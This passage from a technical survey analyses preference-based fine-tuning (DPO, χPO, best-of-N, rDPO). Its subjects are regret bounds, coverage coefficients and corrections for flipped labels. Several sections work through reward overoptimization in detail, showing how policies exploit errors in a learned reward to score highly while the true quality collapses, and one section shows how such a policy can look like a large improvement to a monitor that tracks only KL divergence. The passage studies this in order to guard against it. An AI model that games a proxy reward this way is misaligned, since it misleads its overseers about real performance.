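Each half of the common responses consists of many different responses. The class contains only the two predictors, and its pointwise misspecification is 0.05. If both responses in each comparison come from π_ref and the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the mean KL divergence per comparison is 0.000624 for the spread predictor and 0.000601 for the concentrated one. Maximum likelihood with unlimited data therefore picks the concentrated predictor. The difference is so small that detecting it reliably takes millions of comparisons. With a few thousand, maximum likelihood is about equally likely to pick either predictor.

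A policy that maximizes the spread predictor gives a common response and has no regret, but one that maximizes the concentrated predictor always gives the rare response, because that predictor assigns it a reward of 0.51 and the common responses 0.50. If the comparator gives common responses, the comparator error is 0, the optimization gap is −0.01 and the learned-policy error is 0.50, which sum to a regret of 0.49. Training has reduced the expected reward from about 0.495 under the reference policy to 0.01.

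Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from π_ref wouldn't prevent this, because the concentrated predictor is slightly better there too. Huang and colleagues distinguish overoptimization from overfitting on similar grounds. Overfitting shows up on new data from the same source, but this damage appears only when a policy follows the reward model to responses that the data barely cover.

### How low would the error have to be?

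If C is finite for every policy, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that how small the error must be depends on the data distribution. The paper measures the mean absolute error on the data as a fraction of the reward range. If the distribution gives every possible input some probability, there is a positive error level below which every reward function leads to low regret. But for any fixed error level, there are distributions under which a reward function can have a smaller error and still have an optimal policy with high regret.

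Suppose a policy has high regret, and its responses together make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward function can assign the maximum reward to those responses and match the true reward everywhere else. Its mean absolute error on the data is then below ε, but the bad policy is optimal for it.

Collecting the data differently doesn't help much when there are many bad responses. If a prompt has 1,000 bad responses, every data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of 0.1% or less. To rule out a reward function that overrates a response of probability p by the full reward range, the mean absolute error has to be below p times that range, or the root-mean-square error below √p times it. If p is one in a million, these limits are 0.000001 and 0.001 of the reward range, and a language model can produce bad responses far rarer than one in a million.

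Fluri and colleagues consider every reward function with low error, including functions that no training procedure would select. Their result therefore shows that low error doesn't rule out a harmful reward function. They also find that regularizing the policy towards a reference model doesn't remove this problem in general. In the two-predictor example, maximum likelihood does select a harmful function, even though the class contains a nearly harmless one.

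## How fast does the error grow as the policy is optimized harder?

The learned-policy error is at most √C·‖e‖, where C is the coverage coefficient of the learned policy π. C is the mean of the density ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) under π, so it can't exceed the largest value of that ratio. Every method has a setting that controls how hard it optimizes the fitted reward r̂, and for three common methods that setting gives an upper bound on C. We hold r̂, and therefore its error, fixed throughout.

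### Three limits on the density ratio

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest fitted reward, without changing the model's weights. It can return a response a only if it draws a at least once, which happens with probability at most N·π_ref(a|x), so the density ratio is at most N. If ties are negligible, a response at quantile u of the fitted reward has ratio N·u^(N−1), so C is exactly N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, whatever r̂ is.

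With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is π_ref times exp(r̂/β), divided by a normalizing constant Z. If r̂ lies between 0 and R, the exponential lies between 1 and exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1, so the ratio of the best policy to π_ref is at most exp(R/β).

A *chi-squared penalty* charges for C itself. The learner maximizes

Ĵ(π) − (β/2)·(C(π) − 1),

and setting the derivative to zero gives the ratio

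π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) = max(0, (r̂(x,a) − λ(x))/β),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratios of two responses can differ by at most R/β. Their average under π_ref is 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and the largest at most 1 + R/β.

| β (with R = 1) | Largest ratio, KL | Largest ratio, chi-squared | Its square root, KL | Its square root, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
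| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 | 148 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 | 22,026 | 4.6 |

These are worst cases. Suppose one response has a fitted reward of 1, all others have 0, and β = 0.1. If π_ref gives that response once in a million samples, KL-regularized optimization raises its probability about 21,600-fold, to 2.2%. If π_ref gives it 1% of the time, no method can raise its probability more than 100-fold.

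The table also slightly overstates the KL penalty's disadvantage, because a chi-squared penalty is more restrictive at the same β. For a fairer comparison, take a comparator that always gives a response with probability 1/11 under π_ref. Its KL divergence is log 11 ≈ 2.4 and its half-weighted chi-squared divergence is 5. To guarantee an optimization gap of at most 0.1, we need β = 0.042 with KL and β = 0.02 with chi-squared. The largest possible ratio is then 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, with KL and 51 with chi-squared. A KL penalty weak enough to guarantee this gap hardly restricts rare responses.

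### How C(π̂) drops out of the bound

The chi-squared penalty also has an effect that the density ratio alone doesn't show. Because π̂ maximizes the penalized objective, its optimization gap is at most

(β/2)·(C(π⋆) − 1) − (β/2)·(C(π̂) − 1).

The learned-policy error is at most √(C(π̂) − 1)·‖e‖. If C(π̂) is large, the negative term in the gap outweighs this error, because it grows with C(π̂) itself and the error only with its square root. Whatever C(π̂) turns out to be, the two together come to at most ‖e‖²/(2β). Adding the comparator error, we get

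J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C(π⋆) − 1)·‖e‖ + (β/2)·(C(π⋆) − 1) + ‖e‖²/(2β).

The only coefficient left in the bound is the comparator's, C(π⋆). Setting β = ‖e‖/√(C(π⋆) − 1) makes the right-hand side 2·√(C(π⋆) − 1)·‖e‖. For ‖e‖ = 0.05 and C(π⋆) = 5, this gives β = 0.025 and a regret of at most 0.2. The KL divergence can't replace C in this argument because a policy that always gives one rare response has a KL divergence of only log C, which is much too small to offset √C.

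Huang, Block and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, up to constants, for any reward model, including one from a misspecified class. β is hard to choose because its best value depends on ‖e‖ and C(π⋆), and a learner usually knows neither.

### χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues adapt DPO to a chi-squared penalty in χPO (chi-squared preference optimization). If u is the density ratio, χPO replaces log u in the DPO loss with

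φ(u) = u + log u

and clips the resulting reward differences to the range from −2R to 2R.

The linear part comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from an added KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty alone can give a response zero probability, and then how low its reward was can't be recovered from the policy. With the logarithm, every response keeps a positive probability, and the reward can be recovered from the policy up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The logarithm can have any positive weight without changing the guarantee. If φ differs by at most R/β between two responses, so does u, so the largest ratio is still at most 1 + R/β.

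χPO never maximizes a penalized reward explicitly. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the policy it returns is the best one for its own implicit reward β·φ(π̂/π_ref) under the combined penalty. The cancellation of C(π̂) therefore goes through, and the regret is at most of order

V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β·C + V²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ)/(β·n),

where C belongs to the comparator, Π is the policy class and V limits the implicit reward differences. The factor e^(2R) reflects the flat parts of σ, as κ did earlier. A β tuned to one comparator gives the √(C/n) rate. Without knowing C, the learner can take β proportional to 1/√n, and the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

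The theorem assumes that Π contains the policy that is optimal for the *true* reward under the combined penalty. This is realizability again, stated for policies, and the required policy changes with β. The bound has no term for approximation error. If Π lacks the required policy, the cancellation still holds with the implicit reward's actual error, but that error no longer goes to zero. Taking β proportional to 1/√n then makes ‖e‖²/(2β) grow like √n, so β should shrink as data accumulate only if the data are making the reward more accurate.

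Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the penalties with four responses:

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

With probability about 0.14, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the n comparisons. Both rewards then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The wrong reward's root-mean-square error is only 1/√n, or 0.032 for n = 1,000. With that reward and β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless a₂ 96% of the time and has a regret of 0.48 against a₀. The χPO policy gives a₂ 0.5% of the time and has a regret of 0.003.

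Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that DPO's regret in this example stays bounded away from zero if β is at most 1/(2·log n), which is 0.072 for n = 1,000. By our calculation, a β of 0.145 brings the regret down to 0.03, so this example alone doesn't show that the KL penalty fails. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more complicated construction to rule out every β.

They also compare the two methods on TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task, starting from a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion parameters. The table gives each method's win rate against a baseline, in percent, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

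| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The methods are practically tied at their best settings, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage is that it degrades far less at bad settings. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, where χPO stays much closer to π_ref. χPO still loses 8.5 points between one pass and four at β = 0.05.

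### The best number of samples

In best-of-N sampling, N controls both how widely the method searches and how far it can stray from π_ref. For a single prompt, Huang, Block and colleagues prove a regret of at most order

R·C·log(R/‖e‖)/N + √N·‖e‖,

provided N is at least a constant times C·log(R/‖e‖). C is again the comparator's coefficient.

The part of the error that falls with N comes from drawing too few samples. We could imitate the comparator by accepting each draw with probability proportional to π⋆/π_ref, with the ratio capped at M. By Markov's inequality, the cap affects at most a fraction C/M of the comparator's probability mass, and a few times M draws almost always include one that we accept. Best-of-N takes the draw with the highest fitted reward, so it does at least as well as this imitation under r̂. The part that grows with N is the learned-policy error, where C(π̂) is at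 most N.

Take R = 1, C = 10 and ‖e‖ = 0.01, and set the constants to 1. The bound is 0.56 at N = 100, 0.31 at N = 440, and 1.0 at N = 10,000, where it says nothing. The best N grows like (C/‖e‖)^(2/3), up to logarithms, and the bound at that N like (C·‖e‖²)^(1/3). Dividing the reward error by 8 therefore only divides the regret bound by 4. (They prove that no choice of N gives a better exponent in general.)

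Best-of-N does better if the comparator's density ratio never exceeds C. The part of the regret that comes from drawing only N samples then falls like exp(−N/C). With N of order C·log(R/‖e‖), the total regret is of order √(C·log(R/‖e‖))·‖e‖, which is nearly proportional to the reward error ‖e‖.

Huang, Block and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from them. They compared best-of-N at N = 8,192 with a method that draws from the chi-squared-penalized policy at the best β they found. The tasks were grade-school math (GSM8K), the math and chemistry parts of the exam benchmark MMLU, and harder math problems (MATH). The table shows the lift in accuracy over the base model Phi-3-Mini, in percent, with best-of-N before the slash and the chi-squared method after it.

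| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The reported uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks, so most of the differences between the methods may be noise. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N accuracy rises with N and then falls below the base model's. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because its β was tuned while N stayed at 8,192.

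The worst-case amplification at N = 8,192 is about √8192 ≈ 90, but it occurs only if the error is concentrated on the highest-scoring responses, and most of these reward models still improved accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues suggest that the gap between the methods is small because the true reward in these tasks depends only on whether the answer is correct. A comparator that gives correct answers can therefore have the constant density ratio for which best-of-N is nearly optimal.

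### When the reward is partly right

The bounds so far use only the size of the error, but its relation to quality matters too. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the fitted reward as

r̂ = w·q + (1 − w)·s,

where q is the true quality of a response, s is some irrelevant feature that annotators happened to reward, and w lies between 0 and 1. Under a KL penalty of weight β, training multiplies the probability of quality level q by a factor proportional to

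exp(w·q/β) · m(q), where m(q) = E_ref[exp((1 − w)·s/β) | q].

If s is independent of q under π_ref, m is constant, so the irrelevant feature does not reduce quality and the policy improves as if the penalty weight were β/w. If high values of s occur mostly among poor responses, m(q) counteracts the first factor and can outweigh it when β is small.

Suppose half the responses under π_ref are good (q = 1), half are bad (q = 0), and w = 0.4. One bad response in 100 has s = 1, and every other response has s = 0. Good responses then get a fitted reward of 0.4, bad responses with s = 1 get 0.6, and the rest get 0. The table shows how often the optimized policy gives a good response.

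| Penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 60% | 86% | 92% | 65% | 11% |
| Chi-squared | 60% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

With the KL penalty, quality rises and then collapses, much as it does in best-of-N when N becomes too large. The chi-squared penalty delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, and for β below 0.001 the policy produces only responses that are flashy but bad.

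### Errors without an upper limit

All the bounds on the density ratio under the KL penalty assumed that r̂ is at most R. Without this cap, the KL penalty may fail at every β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) covers this problem, and a short calculation shows how it arises.

Let the true reward lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability under π_ref that the fitted reward is at least t. Consider a policy that follows π_ref except that, with probability h, it gives a response from this high-scoring set. Its KL divergence from π_ref is at most h·log(1/p), while its fitted reward rises by roughly h·t or more. Suppose the tail is heavier than exponential, so that log(1/p) grows more slowly than t. Then we can choose

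h = 1/√(t·log(1/p)),

and as t grows, the fitted reward rises without limit while both h and the KL divergence go to zero. The true reward changes by at most h. No positive β stops this, because the penalized objective has no maximum.

With p = t⁻³ and t = one million, h is 0.00016. The policy raises the fitted reward by at least 155, its KL divergence is at most 0.0064, and its true reward differs from that of π_ref by at most 0.00016. Someone monitoring only KL divergence and fitted reward would see a very large improvement with almost no divergence.

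Lighter tails are less dangerous. If the error is independent of the true reward and exp(e/β) has a finite mean under π_ref, the error cancels from the optimal policy's distribution of true rewards, just as a constant m(q) does in Gans's formula, so the true reward can't fall. For an exponentially distributed error, exp(e/β) has a finite mean only if β is larger than the mean error. Otherwise, no optimal policy exists.

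A chi-squared penalty requires a much weaker condition on the error than a KL penalty does, because √C·‖e‖ is finite whenever the error has finite variance. The variance is finite when p = t⁻³, and the policy with a very small KL divergence has a C of about 24 billion.

Finite variance also lets us describe r̂ by its correlation g with the true reward under π_ref, the approach that Laidlaw and colleagues take in *Correlated Proxies*. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations under π_ref, for one prompt. The fitted reward is then g times the true reward plus √(1 − g²) times a remainder of variance 1 that is uncorrelated with it. Moving from π_ref to π changes the mean of the remainder by at most √(C(π) − 1). For positive g, it follows that

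true gain ≥ (fitted gain − √(1 − g²)·√(C(π) − 1)) / g.

The policy is guaranteed to be better than π_ref if its fitted gain exceeds √(1 − g²)·√(C(π) − 1), and a chi-squared penalty limits this quantity.

A high correlation alone does not guarantee that the true reward will improve. In the example with the flashy bad responses, the correlation g is 0.98. At β = 0.03, the KL-penalized policy has C = 157 and a fitted gain of 1.86 standard deviations, but it would need a fitted gain of 2.62 to rule out a loss in true reward. The formula allows a loss of up to 0.78 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 0.77.

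## What can be guaranteed when labels are flipped at random?

If each label flips at random with probability q below one half, the better response still wins most of its comparisons. However, a learner that ignores the flips can end up with the wrong policy, no matter how much data it has. If q is known, a small change to the loss removes this persistent error, though the learner needs more data than it would with clean labels.

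### Why ignoring the flips leaves an error floor

Suppose each label is flipped with probability q = 0.2, and one response has a reward 2 higher than another. Under Bradley–Terry, the better response wins 88% of comparisons before flipping and 73% after, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.99. A true difference of 4 appears as 1.32. The first difference shrinks by about half and the second by about two thirds, so no single rescaling of the fitted rewards restores both.

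Labels flipped at random don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. If three responses have rewards 4, 2 and 0 and 20% of labels are flipped, the reward gap between each adjacent pair appears to be 0.99. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between the best and worst should then be 1.97, but it appears to be 1.32. No reward function reproduces all three gaps. Flips therefore turn a realizable problem into a misspecified one, and the fitted reward function depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

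In the following example, each response has its own reward parameter, and annotators compare only three pairs: a with d, b with c, and c with d.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward, q = 0 | Fitted reward, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 1.36 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 1.97 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 0.99 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With unlimited labels, 20% of them flipped, the fitted reward ranks b above a, and a policy that maximizes it has a regret of 1. The labels compare a with d directly, and a's lead can never appear larger than 1.39 because no response wins more than 80% of the observed comparisons. They measure b's lead over d in two smaller steps, which shrink less.

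This reversal can't happen if both responses in each pair come independently from π_ref and every response has its own parameter. The fit then ranks responses by their average win rate against π_ref, and flips move all of these rates towards one half by the same proportion. This guarantee does not generally hold for linear or neural reward classes.

### A loss that cancels the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss on each comparison with

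[(1 − q)·loss(observed label) − q·loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2q).

They call DPO with this loss rDPO. To see why it works, write L for the loss on the honest label and L′ for the loss on its reverse. The numerator is (1 − q)L − qL′ if the label didn't flip and (1 − q)L′ − qL if it did, so its mean is

(1 − q)·[(1 − q)L − qL′] + q·[(1 − q)L′ − qL] = [(1 − q)² − q²]·L = (1 − 2q)·L.

Dividing by 1 − 2q leaves L, the clean loss.

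The proof doesn't depend on the form of the loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction works for training a separate reward model and for DPO variants with hinge or squared loss. The proof also holds for every reward function in the class, whether or not the class contains the true one. With unlimited data, minimizing the corrected loss therefore selects the same member of R as training on unflipped labels would. If the class is misspecified, its error floor remains, but flips at a known rate don't raise it.

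*Label smoothing* looks similar but has the opposite effect. It uses

(1 − q)·loss(observed label) + q·loss(reversed label),

which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). Let z be the fitted reward of the observed winner minus that of the loser. The logistic loss on the reversed label is then the loss on the observed label plus z, so the two methods become

- corrected loss: −log σ(z) − z·q/(1 − 2q),
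- label smoothing: −log σ(z) + z·q.

Random flips shrink the fitted reward difference. The correction enlarges it to compensate, while smoothing shrinks it further. With unlimited data, smoothing at rate q gives a fitted probability of q + (1 − 2q)·p̃, where p̃ is the observed preference probability. Flipping the observed labels a second time, with probability q, would give the same result.

| True reward difference | Uncorrected | Label smoothing | Corrected |
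|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 4 |

(These are the fitted differences for q = 0.2, unlimited data and a single pair of responses.)

Smoothing makes the fit more stable on small samples. Suppose the flip rate is q = 0.2 and one response wins 9 of its 10 comparisons with another. The corrected estimate of its win probability is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.17, which is impossible, and the corrected loss keeps falling as the reward difference z grows. The learner has to cap the rewards or the parameters to get a finite answer. With smoothing at q = 0.2, the fitted difference for a single pair never exceeds 1.39.

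A third option is to put the flips into the likelihood and minimize −log(q + (1 − 2q)·σ(z)). Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this as the exact likelihood for a known flip rate and the smoothed loss as an upper bound on it. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the mean of the exact loss differs from the clean loss. But the exact loss is still minimized at the true reward if the class contains it, so the objection matters only for a misspecified class, where the two losses may select different members. The exact loss has the advantage that no single comparison can contribute more than −log q, or 1.61 at q = 0.2, but it is harder to optimize because it is not convex in z.

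### The theorem and its price

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a regret bound for rDPO under these assumptions:

- The log-probabilities of the policies are linear in d known features, up to normalization, and both features and parameters are bounded.
- The policy class contains π⋆, the best policy for the true reward under the KL penalty of weight β. This policy is also the comparator.
- Each label flips independently with a known probability q < 1/2.
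- Under π_ref, the features vary in every direction.

Let C be the largest ratio between the variance of the features under a policy and under π_ref, over all policies in the class and all directions in feature space. This is an all-policy coefficient. With high probability, the regret is then of order

√C · [ κ/(β(1 − 2q)) · √(d/n) + (d/n)^(1/4) ],

up to logarithms and the bounds on rewards and parameters. As before, κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ, here over the reward differences that the policies can express. If the sample covariance of the feature differences is invertible, the paper drops the second term.

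The proof first bounds the error in the policy's parameters. Before the division by 1 − 2q, the corrected loss is flatter around its minimum than the clean loss by a factor of 1 − 2q, while the noise in its gradient stays about as large. The parameter error therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q), and the number of comparisons needed for a given regret grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)².

| Flip rate q | Factor in the error | Factor in the sample size |
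|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 |

These factors compare one upper bound with another, and the actual effect of the flips can be larger. For a single pair, the corrected estimate of the preference probability is (observed share − q)/(1 − 2q). If q = 0.2 and the two responses are equally good, matching the accuracy of unflipped labels takes 2.8 times as many comparisons. If one response wins 95% of comparisons before flipping, it takes 10.4 times as many. Unflipped labels for such a lopsided pair are almost always the same, so the flips add more noise relative to what was already there.

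Both terms, and therefore the regret, go to zero as n grows, even if 40% of the labels flip. This is possible because the learner knows exactly how the flips changed the probabilities and can undo the change.

### The dispute over the rate

Zhou and colleagues, in *Square χPO*, criticize this analysis for giving only a rate of n^(−1/4) for linear models, requiring all-policy coverage, and having a regret bound that does not go to zero for general policy classes. The criticism about coverage is plainly correct, but the other two need some qualification.

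The second term in the bound gives the slow rate of n^(−1/4). With d = 100 and a million comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.01 but (d/n)^(1/4) is 0.1, and halving (d/n)^(1/4) takes 16 times as much data. In the invertible case, however, Chowdhury and colleagues get a faster rate of n^(−1/2), which is the only rate their abstract mentions.

The faster rate follows from their own coverage assumption once n is large enough. If v is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance under π_ref, their concentration bound implies that the sample covariance is invertible when n exceeds a multiple of d·log(d)/v². They consider v of order 1/d reasonable for features of length at most 1, so this threshold is of order d³·log d, or several million comparisons for d = 100 with constants set to 1. The criticism therefore holds for smaller datasets, as far as this proof shows, but not in the limit.

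According to the original paper, the error does not vanish for neural policies. In that case, the paper's bound on the parameters contains an extra term that depends on the curvature of the network's output and doesn't shrink with n. This term remains when q = 0, so the flips don't cause it. It resembles the curvature term that the proof method introduced into the early bound of Zhu and colleagues. An upper bound that stays above zero doesn't show that rDPO fails for neural networks.

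For their own method and random flips alone, Zhou and colleagues prove a regret of order

(V/R)·e^(2R)·√C·(1/(1 − 2q))·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n)

for a general policy class Π, where C is now the comparator's coefficient and V and R are the same limits as in χPO. The theorem needs a known q, a β chosen for the comparator, and a class that contains the best policy for the true reward under χPO's combined penalty. It is therefore another realizability result, with a better dependence on coverage.

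The method codes labels as +1 and −1, divides them by 1 − 2q and fits 2σ(z) − 1 to them by least squares. The correction of Chowdhury and colleagues, applied to the same squared loss, gives the same objective up to a constant, so the improvement comes from the penalty and the analysis rather than the treatment of flips. With the chi-squared penalty, the guarantee requires single-policy rather than all-policy coverage. The least-squares analysis bounds the error in predicted preferences directly, without going through the parameters, so the bound doesn't depend on the curvature of the network.

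### Flips added for privacy

Sometimes flips are deliberate. A preference label can reveal something about the annotator, for example a political opinion, and *randomized response* protects it by adding noise before anyone stores the label. Warner introduced this technique in 1965 for surveys in which people might otherwise give evasive answers. With privacy parameter t (usually written ε), the software reports the true label with probability e^t/(1 + e^t) and the reverse otherwise. The flip rate is therefore

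q = 1/(1 + e^t).

The software is at most e^t times as likely to report any given label under one true label as under the other, a property called local differential privacy. A smaller t means more privacy and more flips.

Zhou and colleagues note that this noise is the same as random flipping after a change of parameters, so a theorem about one applies to the other. The factor 1/(1 − 2q) becomes (e^t + 1)/(e^t − 1). The bound requires 1.2 times as much data as without privacy at t = 3, where the flip rate is 4.7%, and 4.7 times as much at t = 1, where the flip rate is 27%.

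Privacy noise is also the clearest case in which the flip rate q is known, because the system's designer chose it. Correcting for q doesn't remove annotators' own mistakes, however. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random and the software then flips 27%, correcting for the 27% gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on the annotators' labels, and the 10% of flips in those labels still leave an error floor.

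### When the flip rate is unknown or wrong

Suppose the true rate is q but the learner uses q′. With unlimited data, the corrected fit for a single pair turns a true preference probability p into

1/2 + (p − 1/2)·(1 − 2q)/(1 − 2q′).

If the true flip rate is q = 0.2 and the learner assumes q′ = 0.1, it estimates true reward differences of 2 and 4 as 1.30 and 1.83. These estimates are better than those with no correction, but they are still compressed because the assumed rate is too low. If the learner assumes q′ = 0.25, it estimates the difference of 2 as 3.10, and the difference of 4 has no finite estimate because the formula gives a probability above 1. A rate set too high therefore pushes large differences to whatever cap the learner has imposed.

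Either way, the probabilities are off by at most |q − q′|/(1 − 2q′). If the flip rate is off by 0.05 around q′ = 0.2, this bound is 0.083. The error in the probabilities doesn't shrink with more data. Converting probabilities to rewards can multiply it by κ, and the shift from π_ref to the learned policy can multiply the result by √C.

The learner can't estimate q from the labels when there are only two responses, since an observed win rate of 80% fits both an 80% preference without flips and a near-certain preference with 20% flips. With more responses, the Bradley–Terry model provides a check, because the differences in reward between neighbouring responses must add up to the overall difference. In the example with rewards 4, 2 and 0, correcting at a rate of 0.1 gives neighbouring differences of 1.30 each, which sum to 2.60, but an overall difference of 1.83. The sum matches the overall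 difference only when the correction rate is 0.2.

This check needs large reward differences. If the rewards are 0.4, 0.2 and 0 and q = 0.2, the differences between neighbouring rewards, estimated without correcting for flips, add up to 0.239. The overall difference, estimated the same way, is 0.238, so the flips are almost impossible to distinguish from rewards on a smaller scale. The check also assumes that Bradley–Terry holds for honest labels. If it doesn't, the misfit may look like flips.

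In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune q by training with several values and choosing the one with the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Flips in the held-out labels do little harm, since they change an accuracy of A to q + (1 − 2q)·A, which preserves the order of the candidates. But accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so it is a poor measure of whether the reward differences have the right size.

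If the flip rate varies with the prompt and the learner knows each rate, the correction is still unbiased, because the proof treats each comparison separately. Using the average rate for every prompt distorts the estimates. Suppose half the prompts have no flips and the other half have a flip rate of 0.4. Correcting all of them at 0.2 turns a true reward difference of 2 into 0.52 on the noisy prompts and pushes the estimate to the cap on the clean ones. The better response still ranks higher on each prompt taken alone, but a reward class that shares parameters across prompts will mix the two distortions. If the rate exceeds one half for some pairs, for instance because annotators usually choose a confident wrong answer, the majority label for those pairs is wrong and a global correction makes the error larger.

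Luo and colleagues avoid a global rate by giving each comparison its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The model's probability for the observed label is

1/2 + (w − 1/2)·tanh(z/2).

A weight of w = 1 gives ordinary DPO, w = 1/2 makes the comparison irrelevant, and w = 0 reverses it. The method alternates between fitting the policy and updating the weights, with a penalty that keeps w at exactly 1 unless the current fit contradicts the label clearly enough.

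They also prove a limit on how well any such method can identify individual flips. When a label has a 50% chance of being flipped, a test based on that label alone errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|D|), even if the learner knows the true reward difference D. This probability is 12% for a difference of 2. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires differences of order log n. Their consistency theorem therefore assumes a linear model in which reward differences grow faster than log n. It also assumes a starting fit that points in roughly the right direction. The theorem allows a fixed share of labels to be flipped, and which labels are flipped may depend on the features of the comparisons.

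When n = 10,000, log n is 9.2. With a difference that large, an honest annotator picks the worse response about once in 10,000 comparisons, so the theorem applies to annotators who are almost never unsure. rDPO's regret vanishes even though it doesn't identify any flips, but only because the flip rate is known and the flips don't depend on the content.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The model continued the first 20 tokens of IMDb reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels. The table shows the mean reward after training for DPO and for a separate reward model followed by the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

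| Training | No flips | Flips, uncorrected | Flips, smoothed | Flips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The DPO results match the theory, though the setting favours the correction. Before the flips, the review that the classifier scored higher always won, so its preference probability was 1 and the ideal reward difference was unbounded. With 40% of labels flipped, uncorrected DPO trains towards a difference of 0.41 and smoothing towards 0.08, while the corrected loss pushes the difference as high as possible. In the PPO experiment, smoothing did better than no correction, which doesn't follow from the analysis of smoothing's bias.

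Another experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues without adding flips. Tuning on held-out accuracy gave q = 0.1. With Llama-2-7B, the reported improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

In a more recent experiment, the order was the same for three of four models. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on about 27,000 safety comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, again with the original labels. The table shows percentage win rates judged by GPT-4.1 mini. Dr. DPO is a variant that guards against worst-case noise in the data. CompassDPO mixes in the reversed loss for a few comparisons that the current policy strongly contradicts, and softly caps the largest losses in each batch.

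| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.2 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 59.5 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 88.9 | 90.2 |

rDPO beats DPO and cDPO on all four models, but this is weak evidence that it corrected any flips. Nobody knows the flip rate of the original labels, and the extra term in the corrected loss pushes the policy further from π_ref even when there are no flips at all. Smoothing holds it back. If the data reward a large move towards refusing harmful requests, the same ranking could arise from the strength of optimization alone. Liu and colleagues also trained on deliberately flipped labels, which separates the two explanations better, and report that CompassDPO's advantage was especially clear there. Their method comes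 without a regret bound.

Luo and colleagues flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels when fine-tuning a language model. They report that their method's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and that it exceeded the win rate of DPO trained without added flips. Undoing the added flips could at most bring DPO back to its performance on the original labels, so the advantage over that performance must have another source, such as correcting mistakes already in the original labels or a change in how hard the method optimizes.

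## What can be guaranteed when an adversary corrupts part of the data?

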